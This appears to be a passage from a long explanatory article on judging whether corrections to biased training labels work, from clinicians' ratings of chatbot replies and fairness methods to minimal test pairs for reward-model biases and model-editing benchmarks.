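The rule with the largest disagreement shows how hard it is to say who was right. None of the training cases that fitted it ended in successful removal of the tube within the 12 hours, yet the clinicians ranked it among the most favourable, 43rd of 46. The success rate was 20% in the held-out data from the first unit and 40% at the second unit, so the zero was clearly unreliable and dropping the rule was sensible. But Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians ranked the rule so high because they had misread it. It covered children who had been on the ventilator for only 12 hours, and the clinicians may have pictured children whom doctors already thought ready to come off.

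Both teams proposed giving an objection more weight when the clinicians agree. This limits the influence of one person's odd opinion, but it gives the most weight to mistakes that the whole profession shares. Surveying more clinicians would not fix this, and Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that expert input is no help if the experts share a bias.

### Clinicians grading a chatbot

A language model has no short list of rules for an expert to read, so experts mostly judge its answers. In a well-known case, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, in October 2025 to improve its replies to people who show signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thinking or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). One aim was to stop the model from affirming delusions, a correction that users' own preferences might not reward.

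More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, advising on policy or rating replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult prompts and compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. They found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired replies in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, 52% fewer in those about self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance.

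These differences are large, and the raters had relevant training. But the figures are relative and come without the underlying rates. A 39% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%, which would leave users with very different risks. OpenAI also does not say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply. If they did, they may have rated the new, safer model's replies more kindly. Clinicians from the same network had also helped to define a good reply, and OpenAI does not say how far the two groups overlapped. If the same people did both, their ratings would partly measure how well the model had learned their own advice.

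Blinding is easy to arrange for text. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), psychiatrists rated answers from two systems without knowing which system wrote each one, though they knew all the answers came from language models. Blinding can fail if a model has a recognisable style, and a correction that adds crisis hotlines to every reply would be easy to spot. Blinding also does not correct for beliefs that all the raters share.

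### How far the experts agree

OpenAI reported that its clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. How good this is depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. If two raters each call half of the replies undesirable, at random, they will agree on 50%. If they each call 20% undesirable, they will agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, removes this effect:

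kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With 77% observed agreement, kappa is 0.54 in the first example and 0.28 in the second. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model and human experts agreed on 78% to 87% of verdicts about harmful counselling, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, studied clinicians' disagreement more closely. After practising with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models to invented mental-health messages, without knowing which model wrote each one. For each of eight qualities, such as empathy and potential for harm, the team calculated a reliability coefficient that compares differences between replies with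 differences between raters. Values below 0.40 count as poor, and all eight were between 0.09 and 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on attention deficit disorder.

The experts disagreed in a largely consistent way. One quality they scored was how clearly a reply stated the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 because a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not to a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply was not presented as therapy and suggested professional help. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases, and the average of 3 reflects neither opinion.

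Some of this matters less than it seems when judging a correction. If a strict rater marks every reply down by the same amount, the strictness cancels out when that rater compares the old model with the new one. Reliability coefficients are also low when the replies are of similar quality, which may be true of four modern chatbots. But if the correction adds a reminder that the user is talking to an AI, the strict psychiatrist will see a great improvement and the lenient one little or none. Readers who see only the average can't tell that the result depends on whom the developers asked.

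Experts' agreement also varies with the question they are asked. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians sorted a chatbot's conduct in simulated conversations into categories such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm", and their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 replies to people seeking emotional support. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The lower figure is a problem for anyone correcting sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users, because endorsement is close to that trait.

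OpenAI's later work relies less on clinicians to grade the finished model, at least in what it has published. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes changes that help ChatGPT notice danger building up over a long conversation or across several. It reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. Clinicians advised on the design, but the figure comes from internal evaluations, and OpenAI gives no measure of clinicians' agreement with them. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presents an open benchmark that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts and that covers everyday problems as well as emergencies. Outside researchers can at least examine the benchmark and dispute its standards.

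In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published independent results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of leading models. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, an improvement in the same direction as the clinicians' ratings from 2025. They still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut requests, such as creative writing and role-play about suicide. Clinicians who grade only replies to open distress would miss those failures.

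## Scoring against better labels

Experts who object to a label can often name a better one. If someone has also recorded the better label for at least some cases, developers can measure whether a correction helped without relying on the expert's opinion of the model.

Developers train the original model on the faulty labels and then correct it. They score both models on the same held-out cases, once against the faulty labels and once against the better ones. In the decomposition of squared error, the average m changes with the labels, so a correction that moves predictions away from the old average may move them towards the new one. A good correction can then lose on the faulty labels and gain on the better ones. If it loses on both, developers can no longer blame the faulty labels. For a language model, the faulty labels might be quick votes between answers, and the better ones the choices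 of people who had checked the facts.

### Cost in place of health need

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th percentile.

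The algorithm used insurance claims from one year, without the patient's race, to predict medical costs in the next. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they face barriers to care and receive worse treatment. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient.

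To estimate the effect on enrolment, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients in the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, each with a different label, and tested them on the third of the data they had held out. For each model, they took the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk and added up those patients' share of everyone's costs and illnesses:

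| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from the first label to the third makes the model find about 40% more of the illness, measured by chronic conditions, but about a quarter less of the spending, so the switch is a clear failure when judged on total cost. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten leading algorithms, including this one, and measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A company that switched to predicting illness would probably have scored worse.

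The new label almost doubled the share of Black patients, but the share was still well below the 46.5% that the swap produced. The swap used the illnesses patients turned out to have, while a model has to predict them.

Each model in the table does best on its own training label, so the third model's lead on chronic conditions doesn't prove that they are the better label, and other evidence is needed to justify using them. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase some other kinds of spending. Physical measurements also support the choice, because at the same score Black patients had higher blood pressure (by 5.7 mmHg) and worse control of diabetes.

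The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. The Black patients made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9) although they were sicker. If more of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the true gap is larger than the measured one. The programme is meant to help patients, so both labels also depend on the assumption that the neediest patients benefit most, which neither column of scores tests.

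When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index of predicted health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. These figures describe which patients the algorithm would select, but they don't show whether anyone's health improved.

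The hospital's doctors had corrected little of this. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

### Guessed and actual school results

The hospital had the better label for every patient, so the researchers could retrain on it. Developers often have too few better labels to do that and have to correct the model in some other way. Fairness methods are the best-studied corrections of this kind. They change the training data, the training objective or the final decisions so that a model treats groups more equally, for example by accepting the same share of men and women. Researchers have often found that this lowers accuracy, but they usually measured accuracy on labels that had the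 same bias as the training data.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compares ten fairness methods on a dataset of 856 school pupils with two labels each. One label records whether the pupil actually succeeded at school. The other is an experiment participant's guess, based on only some facts about the pupil. *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022) describes the guesses as biased against men. Defrance and colleagues trained a small neural network on the guesses, applied each method at several strengths, and scored the results on both labels.

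Models that treated the groups more equally were less accurate when scored on the guesses, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate when scored on the actual results. The methods that had managed the trade-off best on the guesses did worse on the actual results, so a developer who chose among the ten methods by their scores on the guesses would have tended to choose badly. Perhaps the methods that lose the least accuracy on the guesses are the ones that keep most of the guessers' mistakes.

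This is the most direct evidence that the usual test can rank corrections in the wrong order, but it comes from a single small dataset. The guesses also come from an experiment, and people who make real decisions about pupils may be biased in other ways.

### When a fairness rule recovers the right answer

Simulations can supply as many better labels as a researcher wants. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) took the COMPAS dataset, which records whether defendants in a Florida county reoffended within two years. They treated the recorded outcomes as true, then falsified some of them depending on the defendant's group. In one version, they first removed cases until both groups had the same rate of reoffending.

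In that version, models trained with fairness methods sometimes had lower F1 scores than an ordinary model on the falsified labels. On the true labels they scored higher, and their lead grew as the team falsified more labels. The lead is partly a result of the setup, since a method that equalises two groups has an advantage when the groups really are equal. Wick and colleagues admit that the argument can look circular, but reply that equal treatment doesn't guarantee accuracy, because random guessing is also perfectly fair.

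When the groups' true rates differed, the fairness methods lowered accuracy on the true labels if the label bias was small and raised it if the bias was large. A correction based on a false assumption can apparently still help if the labels are biased enough.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove when a fairness rule will lead training back to the best possible model. In an invented example, 300 job applicants belong to group A and 100 to group B. In each group, the best possible model accepts half of the applicants, and 80% of its acceptances and 80% of its rejections are correct. A biased manager has recorded half of the qualified applicants in B as unqualified. The model accepts 50 people in B, of whom 40 are qualified but only 20 are recorded as qualified. It rejects the other 50, of whom 10 are qualified but only 5 are recorded as qualified.

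| Rule for the 100 applicants in B | Errors by the manager's labels | Errors by the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 25 | 50 |
| Best available rule | 35 | 20 |

Ordinary training on the manager's labels would therefore produce a model that rejects everyone in B, and this model would also score better on held-out data labeled by the same manager.

Suppose developers add a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires the model to accept the same share of applicants labeled "qualified" in both groups. The best rule satisfies this even on the manager's labels, since it accepts 80% of these applicants in each group (120 of 150 in A and 20 of 25 in B). Under the constraint, a model that rejects everyone in B must also reject everyone in A. That would add 90 errors in A and remove 10 in B, so training produces the best rule instead.

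When the only fault is mislabelling of this kind, Blum and Stangl's condition for recovery is:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

Here r is B's share of the population, η is how often the best rule is wrong, and ν is the share of B's qualified people whom the manager recorded as unqualified. The first term is the added error from rejecting everyone in group A. The second is the added error from rejecting everyone in group B, which becomes negative when the labels are bad enough. In the example, the sum is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. If B makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, the condition holds for any ν below 1. The full theorem also covers people missing from the records.

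The proof depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the best rule accepts the same share of both groups and is wrong equally often in each, that its errors are spread evenly, and that the training data is unlimited. It also assumes that the manager's mistakes fall at random among the qualified people in B. If the manager had misjudged mainly the applicants whom the best rule rejects, the two 80% figures would no longer match, and the constraint would push the model away from the best rule.

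Equalised odds, a stricter constraint, would exclude the best rule because it also requires the model to accept the same share of "unqualified" applicants in both groups. By the manager's labels, the best rule accepts 40% of such applicants in B (30 of 75) and 20% in A (30 of 150).

### Wrong labels and missing people

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) analyses two faults in data that call for different remedies. Label bias means that some labels are wrong even though the sample is representative, while selection bias means that some kinds of people are too rare or too common in the data, though their labels are correct. The analysis assumes that either fault depends only on a person's group and true label.

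One common remedy is demographic parity, which requires a model to accept the same share of each group. In the biased manager example, the best rule meets this constraint because it accepts half of A and half of B whatever the manager wrote down. Blum and Stangl treat demographic parity as inadequate for mislabelling too, but in this example it leads training back to the best rule, and Favier and colleagues' analysis also supports using it against label bias.

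The same remedy causes errors if people are missing from the records. Suppose group B has 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants, but half of the qualified ones were never recorded. A perfect rule would accept 50 of the 150 on record, or a third, but half of group A. To accept half of group B as well, the model would have to accept 25 unqualified applicants.

Wick and colleagues had seen this in their simulations. When they made positive cases in the disadvantaged group rarer in the training data, two fairness methods that relied on it overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. Both methods' F1 scores fell on both the true and the biased labels. A third method measured acceptance rates on a separate unlabeled sample that did not have the selection bias. It stayed close to equal treatment and kept its accuracy.

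Favier and colleagues also ran simulations, training on biased data and testing on fair data. The method that did best under label bias trains the model against a second model, which is trained to predict each person's group. This method performed poorly under selection bias. Reweighing counts some cases more heavily to remove the link between group and label. It should in theory suit selection bias, but it did worse than expected, and the researchers have no firm explanation. The theory can therefore help developers choose a correction, but they still need to test the one they choose.

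Biased data alone may not reveal what the unbiased labels were. In a 180-person toy dataset from Favier and colleagues, 56% of the men and 44% of the women have the favourable label. Even if we assume that label bias caused the gap and that the true rates are equal, that shared rate could be anywhere from one third to two thirds.

Better labels can resolve that uncertainty, but they can't make up for people missing from the data, who have no records to relabel. They also wouldn't help with the asthma rule, because the data lack outcomes for asthmatics treated at home. Lenders similarly lack outcomes for the applicants they refused, but they can fill that gap by approving some loans at random.

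### How good are the better labels?

Defrance and colleagues call the actual school results "unbiased" to contrast them with the guesses, but they expect some bias to remain. If the second labels share part of the original fault, the test will tend to undervalue a full correction and favour a partial one. A third measure can help detect this, as the blood pressure readings did in the health-care study.

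Sometimes no better label exists. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a university that wants to admit students by their potential. The university can't observe potential directly, so it has to use grades. Discrimination may have affected those grades, and the university sees them only for students it admitted. The researchers could compare their method with the ground truth on synthetic data, but in most practical settings developers can report results only against a proxy such as grades.

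Datasets with two real sets of labels are still rare. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, list nine earlier comparisons of fairness methods, only two of which used any data with both biased and fairer labels. They made their own pairs from real datasets that show little discrimination. To imitate label bias, they lowered one group's scores, such as exam grades, by a known amount and recalculated the pass-or-fail labels. They trained models on the altered data and tested them on the originals, where they found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. How well each fairness method worked depended on the type of bias they introduced. This approach gives researchers plenty of data with a known bias, but they must assume that the original labels were fair and that real biases resemble the artificial ones.

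Small datasets also give imprecise estimates. Suppose developers hold out a fifth of the 856 pupils, or 171, and the original and corrected models make different predictions for a tenth of those. The measured difference in accuracy is then uncertain by almost five percentage points either way. Averaging over five random splits, as Defrance and colleagues did, helps somewhat, but the splits reuse the same pupils.

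Developers who pay for better labels can compare the two models more precisely by relabelling only the cases on which the models disagree. Where both models give the same answer, the true label cannot affect the comparison. If the models disagree on 400 of 10,000 held-out cases, relabelling those 400 gives a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points for the difference in accuracy. Relabelling 400 cases chosen at random would cover only about 16 disagreements and give a standard error of about one percentage point. Relabelling only the disagreements shows which model is more accurate and by how much, but not how accurate either model is.

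## Constructed test pairs for language models

Developers of language models rarely have a second, better set of labels for the answers they want to score. They have plenty of preference data, but a model with the raters' bias toward long answers, bullet points or flattery will predict their held-out choices better than one corrected for it.

MultiPref is a public dataset with 30,847 votes by 227 annotators. In 59% of the votes, one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and the longer answer won 73% of those. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) trained a small model on these votes in the usual way and again with a correction for length. On held-out pairs of unequal length, the uncorrected model predicted 64.0% of the votes and the corrected one 52.6%. On pairs of similar length, they predicted 52.1% and 51.6%. Over all held-out votes, the correction lowered accuracy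 from about 59% to 52%, and nearly all of the drop came from pairs where length helped predict the vote.

Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the test cases themselves. A minimal pair is two test inputs that differ only in the feature whose influence researchers want to measure.

### One pair, step by step

Suppose developers suspect that a reward model, whose scores guide the training of a language model, gives extra credit for flattery.

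1. They choose a question, such as whether antibiotics will cure a cold, and write a plain answer: "Here is the answer. No, colds come from viruses, and antibiotics only work on bacteria."
2. They copy the answer and change only the first four words, to "What a smart question!"
3. They check that nothing else differs. Both versions give the same facts in the same number of words, so neither accuracy nor length can explain a difference in score.
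4. They score both versions. Say the plain one gets 2.1 and the flattering one 2.9. Reward models usually turn a difference d into a probability with the formula σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d), so the flattering answer would win 69% of the time.
5. They correct the reward model and score the pair again. If the two scores are now equal, the flattery no longer counts. If the flattering version drops to 1.3, it would win only 31% of the time, and the developers have to decide whether that is an overcorrection or a fair penalty for wasted words.
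6. They repeat this with many other questions, because a single pair may have quirks of its own.

No rater has to vote on anything, so the raters' taste cannot affect the result.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs like this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 questions for each feature. The questions for the first three came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the team generated questions that contain an opinion, such as a suggestion that modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly a fault.

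A language model wrote the pairs. When a model rewrites an answer to add a feature such as jargon, it may also tidy the grammar or drop a caveat. The team therefore had it rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to take it out again, and compared the two rewrites. Because both versions had gone through the model, the other changes it tends to make should largely cancel out.

The pairs were still not always minimal. In the sample pair for length, about the benefits of exercise, the long version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. Someone who preferred it might have liked the extra information rather than the length.

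Three people judged each pair, and the team compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models. The scores conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Choosing at random would give a conflict rate of about 50%, and the rates for jargon and vagueness were higher than that. The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, but people preferred the lists too, so the conflict rate there was only about 15%.

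The training data was part of the cause. Annotators had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had one, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have exaggerated these preferences. On the constructed pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

To correct the models, the team took training examples in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the answer the annotators had rejected, and retrained on the results. The average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The improvement was uneven:

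| Feature | Change in conflict with the human majority |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Lists | +4.7 points (12.6% to 17.3%) |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two rises to overcorrection, since the reward models had not originally favoured flattery or lists more than people did. The method may have contributed, because the added examples always put the feature in the worse answer, so none showed a list as the right choice.

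For sycophancy, though, the rise may not be a failure. If people are too fond of flattery, a reward model that rewards it less than they do will disagree with them more often, and that may be what the developers wanted. Constructing the pairs isolated the feature, but votes decided the right answer to each pair, so the results still depended on the raters' taste.

### A bias term for each annotator

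Ferrara and colleagues model the raters' taste directly. Their method extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on votes without a separate reward model. DPO starts from a reference model and gives each answer y an implicit score:

r(y) = β × log(probability of y under the trained model / probability of y under the reference model)

β is a constant that controls how far the trained model may move from the reference. DPO assumes that an annotator picks answer 1 over answer 2 with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), so every vote counts as evidence of quality. BA-DPO adds a term for the annotator's taste:

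probability that annotator k picks answer 1 = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂) + θₖ(δ₁ − δ₂))

Here δ is 1 if an answer has the attribute that the developers declared a source of bias, and 0 if not. θₖ is how strongly annotator k favours the attribute. Training estimates the scores and the biases together, and only the language model is kept for use. In a simpler version, all annotators share one θ.

The extra term changes how much the model learns from each vote. Suppose the model currently scores two answers equally. Under DPO, a vote between them has a weight of 0.5. If the annotator has a bias of 1 toward an attribute and picked the answer that has it, BA-DPO lowers the weight to 0.27, because the bias already explains much of the choice. If the same annotator picked the other answer, the weight rises to 0.73. When both answers have the attribute, or neither does, the term is zero and the weight is the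 same as under DPO.

### Why votes cannot separate shared bias from quality

Suppose two annotators compare two copies of an answer, one signed Emily Miller and one signed Greg Miller. If the name adds nothing to quality and the annotators favour "Emily" with biases of 1.2 and 0.8, they will pick Emily's copy 77% and 69% of the time. If a woman's name instead adds 1.0 to the answer's quality and the annotators' biases are 0.2 and −0.2, the quality difference and bias still sum to 1.2 and 0.8, so the vote probabilities are the same.

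The general proof adds an arbitrary number c to the score of every answer that has the attribute and subtracts c from every annotator's bias. The two changes cancel on pairs where only one answer has the attribute, and on all other pairs neither the score difference nor the bias term changes. Every vote therefore keeps the same probability, so no number of votes can show which value of c is right. This is the two-worlds argument with annotators in place of hospitals.

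The votes do determine how the annotators' biases differ. Two annotators who judged the same pair saw the same difference in quality, so if one picks Emily's copy more often, that annotator must have the stronger bias. If shared comparisons link all the annotators in a chain, the votes determine every difference between their biases. Ferrara and colleagues prove that only the common level of bias is then undetermined, apart from changes that DPO cannot detect either.

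Something other than the votes has to set that level, and in most of the experiments it is the reference model. Training starts with all biases at zero and lets them adjust quickly, so they absorb the shared taste and the language model's behavior stays close to the reference model's. Developers can also set a target, such as signing with women's and men's names equally often. A third option, which the team leaves for future work, is to collect a few judgements from annotators known to be unbiased.

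### A planted bias

To test the method on a bias of known size, the team signed most of 7,177 pairs of answers with first names that signal gender and race. They then simulated 60 annotators who favoured women's names and names common among Black Americans, each with an average bias of about 1. An annotator with that bias picks the answer with the favoured name 73% of the time when the two answers are equally good. The reference models signed with each kind of name about half the time.

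The probability of a favoured name was 0.96 to 0.99 after ordinary DPO and 0.49 to 0.61 after BA-DPO, which removed 81 to 95% of the shift. Scores from a separate reward model, computed with the signatures stripped out of the answers, showed no loss of quality.

This shows that the method can remove the kind of bias it assumes, since the simulated annotators voted according to BA-DPO's own formula, which real annotators may not follow.

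The figures also come from the probabilities the model assigns to all 89 names in the pool, but users see only the name it writes. In the signatures the small model generated, women's names made up 61% under the reference model, 100% under DPO and 74% under BA-DPO. For names common among Black Americans, the shares were 79%, 100% and 91%. By this count, BA-DPO removed about 67% and 43% of the shift. Ferrara and colleagues prefer the probabilities because the usual text-generation method favours names that share a first syllable, which distorts even the balanced reference model's output. That is a good reason to measure the bias by probabilities, but a developer who cares about what users read should report both measures.

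### Reading the held-out gap

Real data have no planted bias to recover, so the team judged the correction by the held-out gap, which is the model's accuracy in predicting votes on pairs that differ in the attribute minus its accuracy on pairs that do not. A model that has learned the annotators' preference for length has an advantage only where the lengths differ, so its gap is positive. As the model loses that preference, the gap should shrink while accuracy on pairs that do not differ holds steady.

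The results below are for MultiPref. R-DPO is an older method that builds a length penalty into training. The extra tokens (words or pieces of words) are relative to the reference model. The two models have 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Training method | Extra tokens, small model | Gap, small model | Extra tokens, large model | Gap, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 96 | 0.126 | 68 | 0.095 |
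| BA-DPO (one shared bias) | 53 | 0.019 | 34 | 0.034 |
| R-DPO | 22 | −0.040 | 8 | −0.038 |

Ferrara and colleagues conclude from R-DPO's negative gap that it has reversed the bias and now favours shorter answers. Judged by answer length alone, R-DPO looks like the best correction.

They are probably right, but a negative gap does not prove it. Suppose one answer in each pair is better by 1.0 and the annotators have a bias of 1.0. An unbiased judge of quality predicts 73% of votes on pairs whose answers match in the attribute. When the answers differ in it, the judge predicts 88% of votes if the bias favours the better answer and 50% if it favours the worse one, an average of 69% if both happen equally often. The gap is −0.04, even though the judge has not overcorrected. Similarly, in the experiment with names, a DPO model had a gap of −0.05 after the team adjusted it until it signed with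 each kind of name about half the time.

R-DPO's accuracy on pairs of unequal length is better evidence against it. In a single training run, it predicted only 46.9% of the votes on these pairs. An unbiased judge should do no worse than guessing, and the longer answer usually won, so a score below 50% suggests a bias toward shorter answers.

A gap near zero also needs checking, because a model that guesses on every pair has a gap of zero too. On pairs of similar length, the small model's accuracy stayed at about 52% after the correction. This is only partly reassuring, because its accuracy was already close to the 50% expected from guessing.

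Even a perfect measurement of the gap would only show that a bias was gone. Developers have to decide separately whether it should be removed, and they can't use the votes to decide. The decision is easy for the names, because a signature adds nothing to an answer about science. Length is harder, because a longer answer is sometimes better when it explains more, and a developer who removes the whole preference for length also removes the part that is justified.

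### When one bias replaces another

Some developers of reward models have already tried to remove the preference for length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they had a correct answer and a wrong one of similar length, plus a wordier version of the correct answer, which was more than twice as long on average. A fair model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often in both versions. Three of the models show the range of results:

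| Reward model | Short correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The older model rewards length. The two newer models, whose developers had selected training data to prevent this, penalise length, so they can score a wrong answer above a long correct one. The team's correction finds the average difference between a model's internal activity on long answers and on short ones, then removes that component before the model gives its score.

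The correction lowers DeBERTa's accuracy on long answers from 83.7% to 46.6%. Taken alone, this drop is misleading. The model could not tell right answers from wrong ones when their lengths were similar, so the 83.7% came from length rather than mathematical skill.

To check for side effects, Fein and colleagues used a non-inferiority test on RewardBench2, a general benchmark for reward models. In this kind of test, researchers choose the largest loss they would accept and check whether the data rule out a loss that big. An ordinary significance test can miss a real drop if the sample is small. The team chose a limit of five percentage points, and all the corrections for simple biases passed. The length correction lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the biggest drop among the newer models was 1.9 points.

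Those losses are small, but the five-point margin is wide. It is about the spread among the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard, so a correction could pass even if it dropped a model from first place to fifth.

The same technique failed on sycophancy. The team added a user's suggested answer to each question. On one set of questions, the correction reduced how often Skywork-Qwen-8B sided with a wrong suggestion, from 36.5% to 16.0%. It also reduced how often the model sided with a correct suggestion on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. A test with only wrong suggestions would have shown just the improvement, so test pairs for sycophancy also need correct suggestions.

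A correction can also push a model towards a fault that nobody was testing for. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a reward model's scores minus a length penalty. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. However, the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy unchanged, so the penalty was the cause. This is probably because expressing doubt makes answers longer, and reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident.

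Ferrara and colleagues saw similar effects. In one run, a stronger length penalty cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with formatting from 62% to 70%. In the experiment with names, when they declared only gender as a source of bias, the racial bias stayed and even the gender correction removed only 28% of the shift. It removed about 90% when they declared both gender and race.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can reliably detect such a replacement. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, and vary only the language model that the developers then train. The correction succeeds cleanly in one case, succeeds with a side effect in another, replaces one bias with another in a third, and overcorrects in the fourth. Any score on the test answers is the same in all four cases, even if the scorer knows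 each answer's true quality. A fixed set of minimal pairs has the same limit.

The remedy is to use the corrected reward model to train a language model, or to pick the best of many generated answers, and then examine the results for quality and other features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two different starting models. These checks only rule out new biases toward the features that were measured. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another.

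### Did the edited fact stick?

Constructed tests are also the usual way to check a changed fact. When a company appoints a new chief executive, text from before the change still names the old one, so held-out text of the same age would penalise a model that someone had updated. Researchers test such edits with questions written for the purpose. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, give an example about the photographer Grete Stern:

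| Test | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the edit | To whom was Grete Stern married? | Horacio Coppola |
| Paraphrase | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | Horacio Coppola |
| Unrelated fact | When was the clock tower built in London? | 1859, as before |

The reported success rates of published methods were about 96% on the first test. Yang and colleagues applied six of these methods to questions that a language model had answered wrongly. When the edited model then answered as it would in use, it was right 38.5% of the time.

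Harder questions explain little of the difference. On an older benchmark, success also fell from about 96% to 44% when the team changed only how it ran and scored the test. Two practices in the old tests had inflated the results most. The first was feeding the model the correct answer word by word, so that after "Horacio" it only had to add "Coppola", even if it would have begun with another name. The second was cutting off the model's output at the length of the correct answer, which hid anything false that came next. The success rate of one method, GRACE, fell from 98% to about 1%, mainly because its edited models gave the correct answer and then continued with wrong information.

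Those figures are for a single edit. When the team made 1,000 edits in a row to the same model, average success dropped to about 10%.

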